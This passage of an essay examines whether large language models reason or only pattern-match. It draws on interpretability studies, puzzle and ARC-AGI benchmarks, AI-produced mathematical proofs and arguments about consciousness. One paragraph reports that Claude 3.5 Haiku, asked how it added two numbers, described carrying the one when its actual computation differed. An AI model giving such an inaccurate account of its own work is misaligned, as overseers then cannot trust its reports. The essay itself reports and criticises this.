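Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, as on a clock. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The sum is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. In GPT-J, an older open model, a few attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token, feed-forward layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into the answer.

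Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on one sum, then on another with a different first number, and copying activations for the original number into the second run. Copying the full activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 points. Copying only the part that fitted the helix, described by nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose nine-number summary. Removing the helix reduced performance about as much as removing the activations entirely.

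The helix can't be the full explanation. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right. "1024" is also outside the range the study covered. But the models clearly distinguish 2 from 4 and use the difference to do arithmetic.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in another way. The paper describes the model's computation in terms of features, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together the two paths gave 95. When asked for its method, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught at school.

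The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year of publication is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal started, and the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The citation wasn't written as a sum, so resemblance to written arithmetic problems is a weak explanation for these predictions.

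Researchers have studied counting in a similar way. Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model must track how many characters are already on the line, even though it receives text as tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text with lines of up to 50 characters. One line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which would have taken it to 51, so the model started a new line. When the next word was "tin", which fit, the model continued on the same line.

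The model represented the character count along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count with a different one, the model changed where it broke the line. Some attention heads rotated this curve to align it with a similar curve for the line width, so that the dot product of the two was largest when the line was nearly full. The model does use the dot product, as in the word-vector argument, but here it measures the space left on a line. The count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters after the first layer, and certain character sequences disrupt it.

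### Two-step recall and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Association alone might explain this, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near one another. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path to this answer through features for Texas. When they replaced those features with ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It named other state capitals when they suppressed the features for Dallas, and gave answers that weren't capitals when they suppressed the features for naming a capital.

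The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The model used two-step recall and a shortcut at the same time, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

Rhyming poems are harder to explain if a model only looks for the next likely word. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features also made the earlier word "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word in 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word 70% of the time. Inserting the features worked only at the line break.

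Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method suggests mechanisms by studying a simplified copy of the model, so the interventions on the original model are needed to test them. The examples show that these mechanisms exist in one model from 2024, but not how often the model uses them.

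### How much fixed vectors can explain

The best modern version of the word-vector argument comes from Barenholtz, who repeated published tests of what LLMs represent, using fixed vectors instead. In one well-known study, researchers used a probe to read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, and called these the ingredients of a world model. To repeat the test, Barenholtz averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each name. He also tried vectors learned separately for each Wikipedia article, which distinguish Paris, Texas, from Paris, France.

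| Source of the numbers | Latitude: share of variation explained | Typical error for places | Year of death: share explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed word vectors, averaged | 59% | 3,038 km | 62% |
| Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles | 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% | 758 km | 82% |

Fixed word vectors can be used to predict where places are because places in the same country share languages, institutions and neighbours. Llama-2 is much more precise, but mostly because it puts places in the right country. It orders places within a country only weakly. When Barenholtz trained the probes on every continent but one and tested them on the one left out, all of them, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing that continent's average position every time, a baseline that a proper internal map should beat.

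The circles have a similar explanation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that how often two words for times, such as months, appear together depends mainly on how far apart the times are. This is enough to arrange the months in a circle, both in simple word vectors and in LLMs. So finding a circle doesn't by itself show that a model uses it to compute anything. In the addition experiments, the better evidence is the effect of changing the helix.

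Barenholtz makes much the same distinction. In 2026, other researchers reported that they could identify the emotion a character in a story feels from activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that altering those activations changes the model's behaviour. In similar stories that never named the emotion, fixed vectors picked the right one out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, against 8% for guessing. That weakens the first finding as evidence of anything beyond word associations, but doesn't affect the second. Barenholtz doesn't claim that LLMs lack world models, and considers interventions one of the best ways to look for them. Another is to use scenarios in which only a quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same, much like the sentences about Mary's children.

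### Orbits without gravity

In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. A rat that had memorised only a series of turns couldn't have done this. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on neural networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on one task, then checked what it carried over to another task that depends on the same facts.

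Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, explaining over 99.99% of the variation. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, m₁m₂/r². A network that had learned to work with masses and distances should need only a few examples to predict forces. But after the researchers trained it further on some true forces, it predicted forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions in one sample of solar systems was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and each of five samples gave a different formula.

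Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. The resulting boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict what came next. This fits with Nanda and colleagues' result, since altering a partial record of the board would also change the predicted moves. But it counts against calling that record a complete model of the game.

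Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. When the network could use the last 100 positions, its activations contained an almost exact description of each orbit as an ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When they limited the network to the last two positions, which is all Newton's laws require, a probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly, rather than the ellipse.

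So a transformer can learn something like Newton's law, at least with help from designers who already know what kind of law to expect. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that the network calculates its predictions from the force. A bigger problem for Sutskever's argument is that the network with the longer history predicted orbits better, so the pressure to predict well favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. Ellipses describe orbits correctly, but they don't explain why planets follow them or what a force would do elsewhere.

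LLMs are trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law, so these small networks are poor evidence about whether an LLM can use physics that people have already written down. They are more relevant to whether training an LLM to predict text would lead it to laws that nobody has written down.

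## Whether models solve problems unlike those they were trained on

Memorised answers and general methods give the same results on familiar problems. A pupil who has memorised the times tables and one who knows how to multiply will both say that 7 × 8 is 56, but only the second can work out 47 × 86. Unfamiliar problems are hard to find for an LLM because its training data cover much of the internet, often including the test questions and their answers.

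To test LLMs on new problems, researchers have given them familiar questions with the details changed, longer versions of familiar puzzles, games and languages with unfamiliar rules, and mathematical problems that nobody had solved. The models did badly on the earliest of these tests.

### School problems with the details changed

By 2024, the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that some of this was memorisation. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's average hardly changed, but many smaller models lost several points, and scores varied from one set of versions to the next.

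Chance explains some of that variation, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). If a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 points. GPT-4o's scores varied by about that much. The templates also tended to produce larger numbers than those in the original questions, which made the arithmetic harder.

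Another Apple experiment, which is harder to explain away, added irrelevant clauses to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total of 190, but several models subtracted the five. These clauses cut GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and the worst-affected model's by about 65. Showing the models worked solutions to other versions of the same question, without the extra clause, did little to help.

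Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason logically. The kiwi mistake does look like imitation, since nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. But children learn the same habit from the same kind of problem, and the study didn't test any people for comparison. The weakness was also already shrinking. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, lost about half as many points as GPT-4o.

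### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Many of the same researchers then tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), using four puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs take 127 and 10 take 1,023.

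On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and above a certain size both kinds failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could reliably solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but not one with 10 discs. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

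A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the method, because LeCun's arithmetic about long answers applies here too. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and only 0.03% with 13, which takes 8,191 moves. The researchers scored whole solutions, so on large puzzles a model that rarely slipped would score much like one that didn't know how to solve them.

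The experiment also had flaws. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that began partly as a joke, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, but the models scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen also blamed limits on answer length. Those limits may explain the failures on the tallest towers, but a solution for 10 discs takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000.

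In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the Apple team's tests. Reasoning models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around 8 discs, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. So the Apple team had found a real weakness in the models of the time, but had overestimated how general it was.

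Later in 2025, a system built on a small OpenAI model solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error (Meyerson et al., *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Each call to the model proposed a single move, and the system chose each move by a vote among several calls. The designers supplied the strategy and split up the task, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have planned the solution. It shows that failures on long puzzles can come from a lack of error correction, which software around the model can provide.

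### Coloured grids

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised answers would be of little use. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the easier puzzles, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that yellow fills every closed outline.

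LLMs did poorly on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Chollet said scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public example puzzles but not on the hidden test puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People with no prior training could solve all of them, but the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models had reached 40% to 50% by December. Chollet believed that OpenAI had spent tens of millions on computing power to train for the test, using the public puzzles to generate many more. He called this "preemptive brute forcing" in an article that wjfox and funkervogt excerpted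 in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. If he was right, the scores rose partly because the training had made the hidden puzzles more familiar to the models.

The winning score in the 2026 contest, announced on 4 December, was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark set for the grand prize, all with programs that run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, copies of an open Chinese LLM write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples, and another agent then revises the results.

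Systems without an LLM can solve about a third of these puzzles. Case and Danger's symbolic solver, AlexNot, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the leading neural entry from 2025. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The far higher scores of systems like Frieder's suggest that an LLM's broad training helps with the rest.

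### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that each have several levels. At each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it can take. Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by trying things.

A system's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes on each level, compared with first-time human players. It gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

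The official results come from games that are not public:

| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
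| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Both harnesses leave the model's parameters unchanged, but they differ in what information they keep as the model plays. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

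OpenAI had found the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness used then deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. When the record got too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Once OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

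The September figures support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 38.6% at medium. With the adapter, it scored about 98% at both. Much of the extra reasoning at the highest setting with the standard harness may have gone into reconstructing what the model had already worked out and lost. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only a notepad would probably also do badly at these games.

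The gap is weak evidence that Astra can't infer the rules, because the same model inferred them when it could remember its own reasoning. It is better evidence that Astra's notes, while good enough for some games, leave out things it needs in others.

According to The Decoder, Chollet considers settings like OpenAI's fair if they are general-purpose, available to every customer and not developed for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons harder, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and cost.

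Some harnesses give the model more guidance. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores somewhat overstate the system's performance, because when it scored below 80 on a game, it replayed the game with a second model or setting and kept the better result. People also devised the procedure, which is a sensible way to investigate any unknown game. The results therefore show that these models could write and test theories when told to, but not that they would have thought of doing so themselves.

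Astra did something similar with its symbolic notes, but without such a procedure. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize's post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call Astra AGI.

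ARC Prize's reason is that the games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Keeping the games secret stops companies from training on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar games, which was Chollet's complaint about ARC-AGI-2. It is unclear how much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from such practice. Even a practiced player has to work out the rules of each new game, though, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most people.

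### Invented languages

An experiment on language separates rule-following from imitation more directly. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to LLMs in ordinary English and asked them to write in those languages or translate into them. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and the researchers gave no examples of correct output. An invented example would be a language that puts every verb first and makes a noun plural by repeating the word before it. A model that wrote whatever usually comes next would get such a language wrong, because hardly any text follows those rules.

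The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, counting Qwen with and without its reasoning mode as two models. They collected 50 outputs from each model for each rule and varied the wording of most prompts, in case one phrasing happened to help. The tasks separated meaning from familiar patterns in three ways. Some tested whether a model used a feature because the instructions called for it or only because the prompt had mentioned it. Others required the model to ignore a similarity in meaning between words. The translation tasks required the model to preserve the relations in a sentence while changing the sentence's form almost completely.

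For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and most models followed most of the rules. A few translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama, the only one of the five models with no training after pretraining, moved in the right direction less strongly than the others. These results are good evidence against what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that statistics about which words occur together are enough to explain what LLMs do.

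That hypothesis is narrower than Bender's claim. Bender and Koller could say that a description in English is still only form, and that a model can follow it without connecting any word to the world. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand as people do or reason in general, and they don't identify what the models represent internally. They chose the five models for different purposes, so the results can't show whether size or reasoning training made the difference. Although the combinations were new to the models, this kind of exercise may not have been, because the internet has plenty of descriptions of invented languages, many deliberately odd.

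### Open problems in mathematics

The solution to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data, so research mathematics is an unusually clean test for memorisation. A great deal of such research has appeared in 2026.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood, has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge proved the conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, in November, working with Claude. Faisal also mentions a proof from OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force.

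A few weeks later, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space used in quantum mechanics, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. In a five-page paper, the model constructed an operator that doesn't.

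On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which one of its internal models disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct "exotic" spheres. One can stretch such a space continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but no such stretching is smooth in both directions.

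In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Fewer were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. djbinder also tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

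Several of these results come with a proof written in a language such as Lean, so a program can check it line by line. Sceptics can argue that even if the model did not memorise the solutions, it may only produce guesses, and the success may be due to the checker, a traditional symbolic program.

According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a Spanish mathematics blog, the model found the argument for the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version then passed computer proof checkers. People therefore had an argument they could follow and check before the formal version passed. With Rethlas's LLM referee, a model can likewise write and correct a research-level proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

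Even a system that used a checker at every step would need a good source of guesses. A checker can reject a wrong proof but can't suggest a right one. A five-page paper is perhaps 3,000 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length. A checker that had tested a billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10²⁷. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that n attempts include a correct proof is

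1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one more than 99% of the time. A checker is then very valuable because it picks out the few correct proofs, but the model must first have raised the chance per attempt from almost zero to one in a thousand.

The better version of the reply is that training that rewards verifiably correct answers probably explains much of the progress in mathematics. The models would still be solving new problems, but in a field where they have had an enormous amount of graded practice. This fits Marcus's expectation that models will do best where answers can be checked, and it limits what we can infer from the results about other fields.

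The proofs may also combine known techniques in new ways, but most human proofs do the same, so this isn't a reason to discount them. Selective reporting is a more serious problem for judging reliability, because solved problems make the news and failed attempts mostly don't. The reported successes show what models can do at their best, but not how often they succeed.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

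Researchers at Google looked for the easiest questions that models still get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that at least one model had failed. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average was 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

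If a model lacked the ability to answer 3% of the questions, it would fail those every time and get the rest right, so its score would stay at 97%. If it instead had a 3% chance of slipping on any question, it would get five independent tries all right 0.97⁵ of the time, which is also about 86%. Real errors will be a mixture of the two, and some variants may be harder than the originals. Even so, much of the drop must come from questions that the models can answer but sometimes get wrong.

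This is the closest recent counterpart to *GSM-Symbolic*, and the models do much better than those of 2024. But it still supports part of the old complaint, that rewording an easy question can make a model get it wrong. A person who can count the chairs in a room will rarely make that kind of mistake. For a company that uses a model thousands of times a day, errors on a few per cent of easy requests may matter more than whether the model can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure models' best performance and hide their worst.

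Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than it did with text. A model that misreads a picture starts from the wrong facts, however well it reasons. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by giving models each frame as text, so a model could learn a new game in a few dozen moves and still misjudge which of two lines in a photograph is longer. LeCun would expect something like this from systems that learned mainly from text, but a poor design for processing images could also explain the exam results.

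### What is left of "only pattern-matching"

Current LLMs do more than retrieve stored answers, so they are not "only pattern-matching" in that sense. No stored answer existed for the invariant subspace problem or the hidden games. LLMs do still retrieve some answers, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin shows, and this may explain some high scores on older tests whose questions have been online for years.

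A more careful critic might use "pattern-matching" to mean relying on surface patterns, such as which words tend to go together. That described some of the models' behaviour in 2024 well, including subtracting the kiwis. It can't explain how a model follows the written rules of a language with no speakers, or works out what four unlabelled buttons do. Surface patterns may still sometimes influence a model's answers when it should ignore them, which would be roughly consistent with the drop from 97% to 86%.

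"Pattern" can also mean any regularity, however abstract. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that everything in their study is pattern-matching in this sense. The claim that models only match patterns is then true, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail at any particular task, because the rules of a game and the methods of number theory are patterns too.

Marcus's version, that performance gets worse as cases move away from the training data, has held up best. Although it no longer predicts failure on every new problem, it predicts that models will be least reliable where practice is scarce and nobody can check the answers automatically. The games and proofs don't test that prediction. Open-ended work would be a better test because it has no fixed rules or clear endpoint.

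The remaining version is about invention. In every case here, someone else had set the problem, and the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. A sceptic can accept all the proofs and still doubt that an LLM would have thought of the zeta function or asked where its zeros are. ARC Prize is building its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. It plans to launch the test in early 2027.

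## Whether consciousness must be understood before general intelligence can be built

Some sceptics accept that models can solve new problems but think that general intelligence also requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Nobody has a generally accepted theory of consciousness, so they conclude that AGI must be a long way off. This reasoning runs together three claims:

- general intelligence requires consciousness;
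- nobody can build general intelligence without a theory of consciousness;
- current models aren't conscious, so they aren't intelligent.

Even if intelligence requires consciousness, people might be able to build an intelligent system without a theory of consciousness. Fire requires oxygen, but people lit fires for hundreds of thousands of years before chemists identified oxygen in the 1770s. A sceptic needs the further premise that nobody could produce consciousness without understanding it. The claim about current models also needs more support. It assumes that someone can tell whether a model is conscious, which is awkward for anyone who stresses how little we know about consciousness.

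Some of the confusion comes from loose definitions. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes AGI as the threshold between "an unconscious tool and a machine with consciousness". But the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Chollet don't mention conscious experience. On those definitions, AGI would require consciousness only if no unconscious system could do the work or learn the skills.

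### What consciousness might do

The psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, published in 1988, gives one reason to think that consciousness must be understood before general intelligence can be built. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously, and their contents compete for a workspace with very little room. The content that wins becomes available to all the other processes, which makes it conscious. Suppose someone reading a novel smells gas. Once the smell wins, the processes for memory, planning and speech can all use it, so the reader can remember that the cooker is old, choose a window to open and warn the neighbours. If the theory is right, consciousness is how people apply everything they know to a new situation.

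Blindsight gives this some support. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but can often point to an object there when asked to guess. They rarely use the information unprompted. However, the damage removes both the experience and some of the brain's connections, so these cases don't show which loss explains why.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, turned a related idea into a proposal for machine learning in 2017, called the "consciousness prior". A prior is an assumption that a learner starts with. Bengio's starting point is that a conscious thought contains only a few concepts, which attention selects from a much larger number. The thought "if the glass falls off the table, it will break" leaves out almost everything else in the kitchen. Such thoughts are useful if most regularities in the world involve only a few high-level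 variables at a time. The probability of a state s of the world is then a product of many small factors:

P(s) = f₁(s₁) × f₂(s₂) × … × fₘ(sₘ) / Z

Each sⱼ contains only a few of the variables in s, fⱼ measures how well their values fit together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A full table for 1,000 yes-or-no variables would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with 302 digits. If 5,000 factors with three variables each were enough, the learner would need to store only 40,000 numbers. It could also reuse the factor about falling glasses in a kitchen it had never seen.

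These proposals make a good case that general intelligence needs some of what consciousness does in people. But engineers don't need to know whether a system feels anything to build one that selects, broadcasts and combines information. Transformers already do something like broadcasting, because each layer adds to vectors that later layers can use, though they have no obvious mechanism that makes information compete for limited space.

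*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay against the possibility of AGI, also argues from self-knowledge. In August 2025, Google's Gemini got stuck in loops on some problems and produced expressions of frustration. According to the essay, Gemini couldn't say that it didn't know because it had no experience of its own ignorance. Part of the essay's evidence is Gemini's own account of itself. Such accounts are unreliable; Claude, for example, has wrongly described how it adds numbers. A system could also estimate its chance of being wrong and decline to answer when that chance is high, which would be useful whether or not it felt doubt.

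### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, makes a more ambitious argument, meant to prove that mathematical understanding can't be computation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an early version in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let S be a formal system, meaning axioms and rules that a program can apply, and suppose S is consistent and covers basic arithmetic. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, the proof could be checked within S, so S would also prove "S proves G", which contradicts G. A consistent system can't prove both, so S doesn't prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

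*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* sets out the rest in five steps, using statements about whether a given computation ever stops:

1. Suppose a program M proves exactly the statements of this kind that an ideal human mathematician can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement G of this kind that M never proves.
3. The mathematician can recognise that M never proves anything false, and can see that G must then be true.
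4. So the mathematician can establish G, and M can't.
5. M could have been any program, so no program captures what the mathematician can do.

Penrose also holds that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He proposes that awareness comes from quantum processes in the brain that involve undiscovered physics and that no computer could simulate. If he is right, even a complete theory of consciousness wouldn't let anyone build AGI on today's chips.

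The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. The mathematician can prove that G is true if M is consistent, but so can M. To conclude that G itself is true, the mathematician must also know that M is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent M can't prove this about itself. A person may be confident that a few axioms about whole numbers are consistent. But M has to capture everything an ideal mathematician could ever prove, so it might be billions of lines long. Experts have been wrong about far smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction, which takes only a few lines to derive.

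Penrose answers that human errors are correctable, so they don't reflect a limit on understanding. But mathematicians can correct each mistake without knowing that none are left. Gödel's theorem is therefore compatible with a program that matches human mathematicians, as long as the mathematicians can't be certain that the program is consistent. The mathematician could add G to M as a new axiom, but the larger system would have its own unprovable sentence, and a program can also keep adding axioms this way.

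People have similar limits. In reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't show that they have a mental power he lacks. Turing (1950) had already argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that although each machine has questions it can't answer, nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that someone who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted all machines at once.

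### What AI proofs mean for Penrose

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem, but these results don't refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which concerns only what a given formal system can't prove. Any proof that Lean accepts is a proof within Lean's own system. Penrose didn't deny that programs can prove hard theorems. With unlimited time, even a simple program that tried every possible proof would find every theorem of a formal system.

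A model that proved a Gödel sentence wouldn't settle anything either. The Gödel sentence for ordinary arithmetic follows from the stronger axioms of set theory, so a program that uses those axioms can prove it. A mathematician who accepts the same sentence may likewise be relying on a stronger system whose consistency they haven't proved.

The proofs do count against Penrose's broader view of mathematical insight. If deep proofs required something that no computer can do, models should have got stuck on the problems that needed it. This year's results show little sign of that.

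Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that LLMs can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. A defender could still say that people supplied the insight, and that may be true of some of the proofs. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results.

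Etingof and Gerovitch also distinguish producing theorems from understanding them, and want mathematicians to focus on understanding. A defender of Penrose could use this distinction to argue that the models prove theorems without understanding them. This is consistent, but it weakens much of Penrose's original argument, which was that understanding goes beyond computation because it lets people reach truths that programs can't. If programs with no understanding can reach the truths that mathematicians actually look for, success in mathematics is no longer evidence of anything beyond computation.

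### Deutsch and creativity

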